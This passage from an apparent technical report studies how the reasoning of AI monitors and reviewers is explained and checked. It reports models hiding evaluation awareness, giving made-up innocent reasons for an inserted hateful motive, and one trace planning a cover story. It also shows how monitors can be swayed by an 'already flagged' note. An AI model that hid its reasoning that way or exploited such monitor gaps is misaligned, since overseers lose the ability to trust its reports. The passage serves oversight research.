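- Deleting a true claim usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to settle individual cases.

Deleting a false claim also harmed the reconstruction more when the claim was related to the text than when it was unrelated. This may help explain why the verbaliser keeps producing false claims. Naming the wrong Korean chronicle still points the reconstructor towards Korean history, so the reward does little to discourage the error.

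All these tests concern claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check against that text. Reviewers of a flag would most like to rely on claims such as "the model intends to hide the transfer", but there is nothing comparable to check those against. The patterns above may not hold for them.

The best evidence about such claims is indirect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They couldn't observe what Opus 4.6 believed, so they varied things that should affect its suspicion, such as the realism of test scenarios. The descriptions mentioned testing less often in more realistic scenarios, as accurate descriptions should. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, the descriptions indicated awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those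 10, the model never mentioned this awareness in writing.

In the comparison set of ordinary use, 2 of 50 coding transcripts (4%) counted as aware, but both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the descriptions had again reflected the topic. A transcript also counts as aware if just one of its 50 sampled descriptions indicates awareness. If errors were independent, a false alarm rate of only 0.1% per description would flag about 5% of transcripts by chance. A rate slightly above 5% is therefore weak evidence of awareness in any one evaluation. The shifts under deliberate changes are stronger evidence, because chance errors wouldn't follow the predicted direction.

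Even an accurate description of an activation doesn't explain a probe's flag, because it covers whatever is prominent in the activation, whereas the probe responds to a single direction. That direction may lie partly in the 20% to 40% of variance that the reconstructor misses. To estimate how much a particular claim in the description matters to the probe's score, a monitoring team could edit the claim, rebuild the activation from both versions, and multiply the difference by the probe's weights. It would first have to check that the probe gives the rebuilt activation roughly the same score as the real one. In one experiment, the researchers edited a description so that even numbers earned a penalty instead of a reward, and added the resulting difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often, as the user had asked.

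### Anthropic's assessment in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain completely how neural networks work by breaking them down into understandable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explains that the team now prioritises research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text has gone better. Tools that do this now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

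The team considers the work urgent because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Investigating an incident often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and if the model didn't write that down, its activations may be the only record.

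The team's caution is a reason for reviewers to treat a description of the model's thoughts as a lead to follow up. In the Russian case, Anthropic's researchers used the description to decide where to look, and the faulty training data confirmed it. A reviewer who reads that an agent "intends to hide the transfer" can likewise look for deleted logs or a misleading report to the user, or remove the relevant feature and rerun the agent. If these checks find nothing, the description alone is poor grounds for accusing the agent of deception, but the reviewer still has to judge the transfer by what the agent did and whether anyone had authorised it.

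## Written reasons given by language-model reviewers

A language-model reviewer gives its reasons in ordinary language, so they don't need to be translated the way a probe's activations do. Its prompt contains a policy, the transcript of a conversation or an agent's run, and instructions for formatting the answer. The reviewer returns a verdict, such as "harmful" or "unharmful", and a *rationale*, the written reasons for that verdict.

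A language model's written reasons can influence its verdict only if the prompt has the model write the reasons first, because it writes one token at a time and each token can depend only on the text before it. Even then, the verdict may not depend on the reasons, or the model may have written them to fit a verdict it was already going to give.

### Good reasons that didn't cause the verdict

There are three things to check about a rationale:

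- *Whether it applies the policy correctly.* The facts it cites are in the transcript, and the rule it cites covers them.
- *Whether it supports the verdict.* Anyone who accepted the reasons would reach the same verdict.
- *Whether it is faithful.* The reasons it gives are what caused the verdict.

Suppose a policy forbids agents to send credentials outside the organisation without approval, and a reviewer reads the transcript of a run in which an agent did that. The transcript begins with the note "Already flagged by the activation probe." The reviewer returns "violation" and writes that the agent sent access keys to an outside server without approval, which the policy forbids. This reason applies the policy correctly and supports the verdict.

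An engineer then deletes the note, and the reviewer passes the run. When the engineer restores the note and replaces the keys with a public press release, the reviewer returns "violation" again. The note was causing the verdict, but the rationale never mentioned it.

This reviewer would confirm whatever the probe flagged and pass whatever it missed. OpenAI's system also sends the reviewer a random sample of unflagged traffic. In a system like that, this reviewer would find almost no misbehaviour in the sample, and the team would conclude that the probe had excellent recall.

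### Scoring rationales for consistency

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, address the first two checks. They use a judging model to give each rationale two scores. *Policy grounding*, S_pg, measures how well the rationale applies the policy to the text. *Decision entailment*, S_de, measures how well the verdict follows from the rationale. A weighted average combines them, with λ between 0 and 1:

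S = λ S_pg + (1 − λ) S_de

The judge's instructions for decision entailment use a scale from 1 to 10. A rationale that fully supports the verdict gets 10, and one that reaches the opposite conclusion gets 1 to 3. The judge deducts two points for each type of harm that the rationale misses.

A low entailment score can mean that the rationale describes harmful content but the verdict is "unharmful" (*under-enforcement*), or that the rationale describes harmless content but the verdict is "harmful" (*over-enforcement*). Wang and colleagues found both failures in a model they had trained on unfiltered examples of rationales and verdicts.

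Their remedy has two stages. In the first, a larger "teacher" model, DeepSeek-R1, receives the policy, a text and the correct verdict, and writes reasons for that verdict. The researchers discard examples with low consistency scores and train a smaller model on the rest.

The second stage works on the small model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The researchers find the heads that matter most for writing the reasons and those that matter most for giving the verdict. They add up each group's average activations to get two vectors, v_R and v_Y. Training then pulls these towards reference vectors, v_R* and v_Y*, from highly consistent examples by penalising

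‖v_R − v_R*‖² + ‖v_Y − v_Y*‖² + η ‖(v_Y − v_R) − (v_Y* − v_R*)‖²

The last term, with weight η, preserves the relationship between the two vectors. The researchers tested the result on five benchmarks of harmful prompts and five of harmful responses. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, here out of 100. These are the averages for the model with 7 billion parameters:

| Training | F1, prompts | F1, responses | Consistency, prompts | Consistency, responses |
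|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 69.94 | 68.05 | 8.02 | 8.42 |
| First stage only | 81.10 | 80.78 | 9.11 | 9.09 |
| Both stages | 81.58 | 81.65 | 9.39 | 9.41 |
| Preference training in place of the second stage | 80.69 | 80.88 | 9.65 | 9.71 |

Nearly all the improvement in F1 comes from the first stage. The full system beats GuardReasoner, the best earlier system in the comparison, by less than one point on each set of benchmarks. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, gave the most consistent rationales but a lower F1 than the full system. A team that chose its reviewer by consistency alone would have picked a less accurate one.

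These scores don't establish that a rationale is faithful. The judge receives the policy, the text, the reasons and the verdict, so it would give the rationale about the access keys full marks. It may also miss the same problems as the reviewer, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may reflect the judge's biases. The teacher already had the correct verdict when it wrote the training examples, so they are justifications written after the fact.

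The second stage bears more directly on faithfulness because it acts on the model's internal activity. Aligning the heads the researchers located also worked better than aligning random heads. But they measured success by F1 and consistency, neither of which shows that the reasons produced a particular verdict. A more direct test would be to edit the reasons before the model gives its verdict and see whether the verdict changes.

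Consistency scores are still useful for finding contradictions. If a rationale describes credential theft but the verdict is "unharmful", a person should review the case, whatever caused the verdict.

### Changing a label and reading the reasons

Researchers can test faithfulness by changing something that shouldn't affect a verdict, as the engineer did with the note about the probe. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), language models chose the better of two answers, and the researchers swapped the answers' labels without changing the text. The judges favoured answers labelled as new (2025) over old (1950). They also preferred answers labelled as written by a human to those labelled as written by a language model, and ranked answers of unknown origin last. Their written justifications didn't mention the labels.

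The experiment uses two measures, which *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) also adopts. The *verdict shift rate* is the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped. The *cue acknowledgement rate* is the share of rationales that mention the label. A high shift rate with a low acknowledgement rate suggests that the rationales are unfaithful. The acknowledgement rate is most informative when swapping the labels changed the verdict, because a faithful rationale can omit a label that had no influence.

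Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, look at how the explanations themselves change. They gave five open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a document and two summaries of it. In most of the experiments, the summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, so there was little real difference to judge. The researchers labelled one as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older summarisation program, and varied the labels:

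- *Blind:* no labels.
- *True:* the correct labels.
- *Flipped:* the labels the wrong way round.
- *Placebo:* badges that look credible but carry no information.
- *Reveal-after:* flipped labels first, then the true ones.

Comparing each condition with the blind one shows how far verdicts followed the labels. Let D be the increase in the share of verdicts for the summary the label favours, O the increase for the other summary, and T the increase in ties, with any decrease counted as zero. The label's share of the movement is D / (D + O + T).

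With a plain prompt, this share was 1.00 for all five judges under true labels but about zero under flipped ones. Judges that followed the labels would have changed their verdicts both times, so the 1.00 is weaker evidence of label-following than it appears. The share can also be 1.00 when only a few verdicts have changed. The result was more striking in the reveal-after condition, where 76% to 85% of verdicts changed when the judges saw the true labels.

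The researchers then took cases where flipping the labels did not change the verdict and compared the explanations with the blind ones. They embedded each explanation and measured the distance between the two embeddings as (1 − cosine similarity)/2. The average distance was 0.75 to 0.81, which they interpret as substantial rewriting. But a distance of 0.75 means a cosine similarity of −0.5, so the two embeddings would point in largely opposite directions. That would be strange for two texts about the same summaries, so the size of the effect is doubtful.

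A second measure tests whether an explanation's wording is closer to a description of the side the label favours than to a description of the other side. The score was about 0.43 for Mistral-7B and 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B, but no more than about 0.10 for the other three judges. Some judges' explanations may therefore lean towards the label's side even when their verdicts don't, although the scores depend on the program that compares the texts.

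Tapwal and colleagues also tested two ways of making judges more reliable. One prompt told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The other made it write notes on these criteria first, with quotations, then locked the notes and had it score the summaries from them alone. To test the prompts, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text:

| Prompt | Verdicts that moved towards the padded summary | Explanations that echoed the padding |
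|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4 to 11 percentage points | 30% to 55% |
| Four criteria | 9 to 14 points | 48% to 70% |
| Locked notes | 0 to 2 points | 15% to 26% |

The list of criteria made the problem worse, perhaps because the judges could justify rewarding length by citing "completeness". Walking a reviewer through a safety team's policy category by category may therefore not make its reasons more faithful.

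Locked notes worked much better, but part of the improvement may come from judges declaring ties. In the blind condition, judges with locked notes declared a tie in 82% to 94% of the equal pairs, while judges with the plain prompt almost never did. A tie is the right answer for two equivalent summaries, but a monitor has to decide whether to flag a case.

The study covers only summarisation and reports no confidence intervals, so its percentages may not apply to safety reviewers. A team can easily adapt the method to its own reviewer by labelling the same transcript "internal employee", "security exercise" and "already flagged" in turn, then comparing the verdicts and reasons. Passing this test wouldn't prove that the reasons are faithful, since the team can test only the labels it thinks of.

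### Inserting a reason and asking about it

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the cause of an answer in the model's own reasoning. They asked three open models 50 questions for which one item almost always appeared in the answer. Albert Einstein, for example, was in over 99% of the answers to "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century". They then inserted text into the reasoning that the model writes before answering, telling it to leave that item out.

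The inserted reason was a hatred of humans in one version and something more plausible in the other, such as pseudoscientific groups having misused Einstein's name. The researchers then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item. They counted an answer as an admission only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own.

| Model | Item still listed: hateful reason | Item still listed: plausible reason | Reason admitted: hateful | Reason admitted: plausible |
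|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The inserted text clearly changed the models' answers, but their explanations rarely mentioned the hateful reason. They often gave a made-up, innocent reason instead, such as a preference for a greater variety of fields. A language model sorted the explanations into categories and agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 93.6% of a sample of 500.

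The admission rates for DeepSeek-R1 may be too low. Hao and colleagues report as many follow-up questions as insertions, which suggests that they also asked why an item was missing when it was still in the list. If the rate covered only the lists that omitted the item, it could be as high as 63% for plausible reasons, but it would still be only about 7% for hateful ones.

The set-up also encouraged concealment, because the system prompt in the sample conversations told the model that its reasoning was private and that the user couldn't see it without permission. That instruction may explain some of what the model left out. The questions also all asked for lists, and a reviewer explaining a verdict under a written policy may behave differently.

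A monitoring team has reason to keep the reasoning a reviewer wrote before its verdict, because asking later why it flagged a case produces a new explanation, which in this experiment often contradicted the original reasoning. In one sample, DeepSeek-R1's private reasoning referred to the hateful motive and included a plan for a cover story, which anyone reading it could have caught. In another, the reasoning described the omission as a legitimate difference of perspective, which would be much harder to spot.

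*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that models' explanations help someone predict what the model will do. The explanations contained information about the model's decisions that its inputs and outputs alone didn't reveal, although some were highly misleading. These findings are compatible with the label experiments, because a reviewer's rationales could describe the parts of the policy it usually responds to and still leave out the note that determined its decision in one case.

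### Asking for quotations

A simple way to make a rationale easier to check is to require quotations from the transcript. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, compared a prompt that asks only whether there was misbehaviour with one that also asks for exact quotations as evidence. Their benchmark has 3,010 cases, half of them harmless. In the results for four models, the miss rate is the share of misbehaviour that the monitor passed:

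| Model | Miss rate: verdict only | Miss rate: with evidence | False positive rate: verdict only | False positive rate: with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 25% | 32% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 13% | 41% | 53% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15% | 7% | 36% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 20% | 39% | 36% |

All four models missed less misbehaviour when they had to quote evidence, but three of them also flagged more harmless cases. On these figures, the precision of Gemini-2.5-Flash falls from about 70% to 62%, even on a benchmark where half of the cases are misbehaviour. Yang and colleagues suggest that models over-interpret text that is easy to quote. A harmless run that mentions passwords contains plenty of such text.

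The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quoting, because the evidence prompt also includes instructions to give the type and severity of the misbehaviour and to be conservative. Its answer format puts the verdict before the quotations. The instruction to quote may change the verdict, but the quotations themselves can't affect it unless the model reasons before answering.

Quotations are useful because software can check whether the quoted words are in the transcript, which rules out invented evidence. But a genuine quotation doesn't show that the quoted evidence led to the verdict. Research on citations makes the same distinction. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that already knows Berlin is the capital of Germany, answers from memory, and then finds a document that agrees. The citation is correct, but the model didn't use the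 document to produce the answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that finding out whether a model used the document it cites requires looking inside the model, since the answer and citation can be identical either way.

Changing the reviewer's input can rule out some explanations. If deleting the passage the reviewer quoted doesn't change the verdict, the verdict didn't depend on that passage alone, although a second incriminating passage might have been enough by itself.

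A stricter arrangement splits the work between two models. The first reads the transcript and selects quotations, and the second sees only the policy and those quotations and gives the verdict. A note at the top of the transcript then can't reach the second model unless the first one quotes it. The note can still influence which passages the first model selects, and the second model may lack context it needs, such as an approval that the first model didn't quote.

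### Turning attributions into prose

Another approach is to compute an attribution for the monitor's score and use a language model only to put it into words. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, describe such a system at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, that looks for *money mules*, people whose accounts pass on the proceeds of fraud. A classifier made of decision trees scores each customer from 280 inputs, and TreeSHAP computes each input's share of the score. A language model then receives the ten inputs with the largest shares and instructions to cite only those ten in the explanation it writes for the bank's analysts.

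The attribution comes from the classifier that produced the score, so this approach doesn't rely on a model's account of its own verdict. Analysts confirmed 89% of the system's alerts, compared with 61% under the bank's older rules. That improvement is better evidence about the classifier, which chose the alerts, than about the written reasons.

Independent evaluators scored the explanations of 20 confirmed alerts for factual accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.20 for GPT-OSS-120B, 3.65 for Qwen3-Next-80B and 2.55 for Gemma-3-27B. The bank deployed GPT-OSS-120B. All three models sometimes exaggerated the SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misread the ratio of incoming to outgoing money.

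In one published example, the written reason is that the "entity" has existed for over 32 years and that "established accounts" can be put to illicit use. The classifier's most important input is the customer's age in days, so the model may have treated the customer's age as the account's age. The customer was a mule, so the flag was correct and an analyst had less reason to question the explanation.

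People also misinterpret SHAP values. Zhang and colleagues report that low activity pushes SHAP values down, which means a lower predicted risk, but then conclude that inactive accounts are the stronger sign of a mule.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) finds that when language models describing SHAP values got an input's direction wrong, 86% of the errors presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Some errors occurred because an input sounded bad. In one set of credit data, for example, having no checking account counted in applicants' favour, but the models often described it as a drawback. When nothing in the prompt seemed to support the decision, the models invented a reason. Similar errors in monitoring would make a false alarm sound better founded than it is.

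Software can catch many of these errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that extracts each input's rank, direction and value from the prose and compares them with the SHAP table. If they don't match, another component sends the writer corrections. This process doesn't check whether the SHAP values accurately reflect how the monitor reached its result.

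Such a check would miss some mistakes in explanations of the three-fact monitor's decisions. For the flagged run, a language model might write: "The run was flagged mainly because it handled credentials. Outgoing data and missing approval also contributed." Every rank and direction matches the Shapley values. But missing approval only raised the score, and the monitor would have flagged the run even if it had been approved. Also giving the language model the threshold and the counterfactual explanations would help prevent this mistake.

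### When stated reasons and attributions disagree

Researchers can also compare a language-model reviewer's stated reasons with attributions. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, using three small language models and loans from Lending Club. They gave each model a loan's details and asked for the probability that the borrower would repay. They also asked whether each input would have a positive, negative or no effect, and compared the answers with SHAP values for the predicted probabilities.

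The written explanations often agreed with the SHAP values. But in Gemma-2-9B's explanation, the debt-to-income ratio had a negative effect, while the model's SHAP values suggested that high ratios raised the predicted chance of repayment. AlMarri and colleagues treat such a mismatch as a warning that the model's explanation may be unfaithful, though it doesn't show whether the explanation or the SHAP values are wrong.

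The stated direction was the model's answer to a general question about how one input would affect a loan application, with no specific loan given. A model could answer this from general knowledge about lending, without describing its own predictions. A wrong answer would show that the model can't reliably describe its general behaviour, but it wouldn't be a false reason for any particular prediction.

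The SHAP values were rough estimates. To save computing time, the researchers explained only 250 loans, switched the inputs over in only four random orders, and used five averaged loans as the baseline. The baseline also made the model score unlikely combinations, such as an excellent credit grade with a very high interest rate. Even exact SHAP values wouldn't be conclusive, given the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues.

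Running the model again is a better way to decide whether "negative" fairly describes the debt ratio's effect. The researchers' SHAP method takes about 440 model calls per loan. With ten calls, they could have set one loan's debt ratio to ten different values and seen whether the predicted chance of repayment rose or fell, then repeated this for a few dozen loans. If "negative" turned out to be right for some borrowers and wrong for others, neither a one-word answer nor an average over 250 loans would safely explain a single decision.

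## Testing explanations for faithfulness and for use to reviewers

Rerunning a model with one input changed can test a single claim about that input. Other tests evaluate whole explanations and the methods that produce them. Most of these check whether an explanation is faithful to the monitor. Testing whether it helps reviewers requires an experiment with people.

### Deletion and insertion

A *deletion* test ranks the inputs by their shares, moves them to their baseline values one at a time from the top, and records the score after each step. If the explanation has found the inputs that matter, the score should fall quickly. For the flagged run in the three-fact example, the Shapley values rank credentials (A) first, outgoing data (B) second and missing approval (C) third. Here are the results for that order, its reverse, and one other:

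| Order of removal | Start | After one | After two | After three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.350 |
| C, B, A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.525 |
| A, C, B | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.325 |

Researchers usually summarise the results with the area under the curve. The average serves the same purpose here, and lower is better. The Shapley order has a much lower average than its reverse, as it should.

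In the order A, B, C, removing the outgoing data doesn't change the score, because removing the credentials has already taken away the 0.50 that the two facts add when both are present. In the order C, B, A, the credentials are still there when the outgoing data is removed, so the score drops by 0.50. Removing the outgoing data alone would have lowered the score to 0.40 and cleared the flag, but someone who saw only the first test might conclude that it played no part.

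This can make a worse explanation score higher on a deletion test. The order A, C, B has the lowest average of the six possible orders, so an explanation that ranks missing approval above outgoing data scores better than the Shapley values. But at the threshold of 0.75, human approval wouldn't have cleared the flag.

An *insertion* test starts from the baseline and adds inputs from the top of the ranking, so the score should rise quickly. The order A, B, C gives 0.10, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.90, while A, C, B gives 0.10, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.90. Insertion therefore ranks outgoing data above missing approval again. Some researchers combine the tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does. Others count how often a removal changes the decision, which is closer to what a reviewer wants to know. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only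 LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) takes this approach and warns that a method ideal for predicting changes in probability may not be ideal for predicting changes in the decision.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

Many explanations name a few inputs without ranking them. *Comprehensiveness* is how far the score falls when those inputs are removed, so a high number is good. *Sufficiency* is how far it falls when only those inputs are kept, so a low number is good. These measures can test the unfaithful explanation from the start, "The agent sent data outside the organisation without human approval", which cites B and C:

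| Facts cited | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| A | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| B and C | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The unfaithful explanation does almost as well on comprehensiveness as the faithful one, because removing the outgoing data breaks up the combination that raised the score. Its unfaithfulness shows up on sufficiency, because a run with only the two facts it cites scores 0.20. Unlike comprehensiveness, sufficiency also shows that credentials alone are an incomplete explanation.

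Another measure, *infidelity*, tests the sizes of the shares. As Sarpong and Commey describe it, the tester removes various sets of inputs, adds up their shares to predict how far the score will fall, and averages the squared error. The result depends on which sets the tester removes, and each method has the lower error on the kind of removal it is based on. If the tester removes one fact at a time, the shares from word removal (0.70, 0.50 and 0.10) have no error, and the Shapley values have an average squared error of 0.042. If the tester tries every combination of facts, the error is 0.071 for word removal and 0.036 for the Shapley values.

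Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained a small model to judge whether a prompt is unsafe and to mark the words that make it unsafe. In a deletion test, they masked the words the model had marked with the most confidence. On one dataset, the model's F1 fell from 86.5 to 66.7 with one word masked, 52.0 with two and 40.4 with three. On another, masking three words lowered F1 only from 87.1 to 77.0.

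Islam and Surdeanu conclude that the explanations are faithful. The marked words clearly influenced the verdicts, but the test compares masked prompts only with complete ones. Masking random words as well would have shown how much of the drop came from damaging the text. On the second dataset, the model still caught most unsafe prompts with the three words masked, so those words were often only part of the reason for its verdicts.

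### Unfamiliar inputs

The main objection to deletion is that it gives the monitor inputs unlike any it has seen. When the score falls, the cause may be that information is missing or that the remaining input is unfamiliar.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with an average colour, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information had survived, and the original classifier failed because it had never seen such images.

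To solve this, they retrained the model after each round of removals and measured how far its accuracy fell. They tested this on artificial data with 16 inputs, only 4 of them informative, using the worst possible ranking, which put the useless inputs at the top. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but held steady with retraining until all the useless inputs had been removed.

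Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods at five levels of removal and trained five networks for each combination, or 450 networks per dataset. More importantly, retraining can't check the explanation of one flag, because the retrained monitor isn't the one that raised it. Suppose again that an agent can't send data outside without an access key. A monitor retrained without the credentials fact could infer from the outgoing data that the agent had used credentials, and score the run about as highly as before. Credentials would then look unimportant, although the original monitor depended on them. Retraining can still help a team choose between explanation methods, although *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that these tests persistently favour blurry attributions.

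The alternative is to replace inputs with something realistic, for instance by having a language model fill the gap in a sentence. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) recommends this, arguing that a model's response to unfamiliar inputs depends partly on its random initial weights, which people don't expect an explanation to reflect. But a realistic replacement can restore the information it was meant to remove. If a tester deletes "access key" from "the agent copied the access key to the server", a language model might well fill the gap with "password". The score would stay high, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the credentials hadn't mattered.

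*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) found this trade-off in images. The more information a replacement removed, the less natural the resulting image was. Filling the gaps with an image-generating model didn't avoid the trade-off.

The choice of replacement can also determine which explanation method scores best. Picard and colleagues prove this for linear models, in which each input contributes its weight times its value. If deletion sets values to zero, the best ranking of inputs puts the largest contributions first, and integrated gradients is among the methods that produce it. If deletion adds random noise, the best ranking goes by weight alone, and plain gradients score best. The team saw similar reversals when they tested more than 15 methods on an image classifier. The methods' rankings were steadier in insertion tests, but 80% of the insertion score came from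 the steps where the images looked least like real ones.

A developer can also produce attributions by optimising the test score directly. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) does this and then examines the computation inside the model. It cautions that a high insertion score shows only that the chosen inputs are enough to produce the model's output along the sequence of altered images used in the test. A team that picks its explanation method by deletion score should therefore repeat the comparison with a different replacement for the deleted inputs and include a random ranking. An explanation method should easily beat a random ranking, but *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) reports that SHAP's average insertion score was lower than the random ranking's when random noise replaced missing inputs.

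### Random weights, stability and agreement

A different kind of test keeps the case the same but replaces the monitor's learned weights with random numbers. The tester then explains the case again. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't have been describing what the monitor had learned. A program that highlights "password" and "key" in every transcript would fail this test, however sensible its highlights look. Sarpong and Commey report that guided backpropagation, a method for explaining image classifiers, produced nearly the same picture after randomisation.

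Passing this test shows only that the explanation depends on the model's weights. Integrated gradients passes, but in Hooker and colleagues' retraining tests it identified the important pixels no better than a random ranking did.

A *stability* test makes small changes to the case, such as rewording a sentence, and checks that the explanation stays about the same. Large changes are worrying if the monitor's behaviour hasn't changed, because a reviewer could get different reasons for essentially the same run. But a stable explanation can still be useless. A program that attributes 0.45 to credentials, 0.25 to outgoing data and 0.10 to missing approval in every run would always pass this test, even for runs that involved no credentials. Faithful explanations sometimes have to change abruptly. For example, if the credentials are removed from the flagged run, the share for outgoing data should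 drop from 0.25 to zero.

Agreement between methods is weak evidence too. KernelSHAP and integrated gradients both assign outgoing data 0.25 in the flagged run, although removing it would lower the score by 0.50. Sarpong and Commey point out that disagreement between methods is informative about the model only if the methods share settings such as the baseline. The tests also disagree, and the method that one test ranks highest is often ranked lowest by another.

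Researchers sometimes compare explanations with words picked by a person or a language model. Islam and Surdeanu used words picked by GPT-4o-mini. On one dataset, their model's explanations had an F1 of up to 79.6, compared with 45.9 for SHAP and 31.7 for LIME. But their model had trained on such choices, and SHAP and LIME were explaining a different classifier. More importantly, a faithful explanation should name any irrelevant word the monitor relies on, and doing so would lower its score.

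Comparing an attribution with the effects of an intervention is more informative. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for 116 sparse autoencoder features. The sizes of the SHAP values correlated with the sizes of the measured effects at about 0.26, and the signs of the SHAP values were almost no help in predicting an effect's direction. This is consistent with Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem that an input's share doesn't show whether raising that input would raise the score.

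### Planting a known cause

A team can test explanations more easily if it knows the right answer in advance, which it can arrange by planting a cause. For example, it could add a meaningless code, "ref-7731", to some of the risky transcripts in the training data and to none of the harmless ones, then train a copy of the monitor. To check that the copy has learned this shortcut, the team would add the code to harmless transcripts and see whether their scores rise. If they do, a good explanation of those high scores should rank the code first.

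Sarpong and Commey describe a procedure of this kind, which Bastings and colleagues developed for text classifiers. Checking that the copy uses the code is essential, because if the copy ignored the code, an explanation that left it out would be correct.

*AttributionLab* (2023) scores explanations against planted causes by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the total attribution that falls on the responsible inputs. If the code is the responsible input and gets 0.60 out of a total of 0.80, precision is 75%. Recall measures how fully the attribution covers the responsible inputs, which matters when there are several.

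This is the strongest check available because the right answer doesn't depend on another explanation method or on anyone's opinion of what the monitor should detect. A method that misses such an obvious cause is unlikely to find subtler ones.

Passing the test is less conclusive than failing it, because planted causes tend to be easy to find. Word removal works best on a single code that raises the score by itself. Natural causes may be spread over many words, or depend on each other as credentials and outgoing data do. Word removal would miss redundant words such as "password" and "passphrase". The test also uses a specially trained copy of the monitor, which may work differently from the one in use.

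A team can make the test harder by planting interacting causes, such as two codes that raise the score only when they appear together, or redundant causes, such as several codes with the same effect. A method that passes could still fail on kinds of causes that nobody planted.

### The Feedzai trial

A large trial of whether explanations help reviewers comes from Feedzai, a company that works on fraud detection. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions of the Shapley value with a control condition that had no explanation. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.)

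Four of the versions use baselines described earlier: all zeros, averages, marginal and conditional. The other four differ in what they put in place of an absent input:

- *Uniform:* a random value from anywhere in the input's range.
- *Joint-marginal:* a value from past cases, drawn separately for each absent input, so that any links between them are lost.
- *Counterfactual:* a value from an altered version of the case that gets a different result.
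- *Filtered conditional:* a value from past cases whose scores fell within a chosen range.

The 37 participants, 5 of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets, covering maternal health, two kinds of credit, income and real card payments. Participants saw the model's risk score and the case's data. Except in the control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four inputs with the largest shares, accompanied by short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

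Each participant worked under several conditions in random order, without knowing which version they were seeing. The analysis adjusted for the difficulty of the case and the participant's experience. The results are odds ratios with standard errors. For accuracy and confidence, an odds ratio of 1 means no difference from having no explanation. For clarity, 1 is the average over all explanations.

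| Version | Deletion score (lower is better) | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0.11 | 1.04 ± 0.20 | 0.57 ± 0.06 | 1.20 ± 0.15 |
| Average baseline | 0.19 | 1.05 ± 0.21 | 1.17 ± 0.14 | 1.49 ± 0.19 |
| Uniform | 0.15 | 0.84 ± 0.16 | 0.79 ± 0.09 | 1.02 ± 0.13 |
| Marginal | 0.16 | 0.76 ± 0.14 | 1.18 ± 0.14 | 1.11 ± 0.14 |
| Joint-marginal | 0.16 | 1.19 ± 0.23 | 1.52 ± 0.19 | 1.20 ± 0.16 |
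| Conditional | 0.16 | 0.99 ± 0.19 | 1.23 ± 0.14 | 1.58 ± 0.20 |
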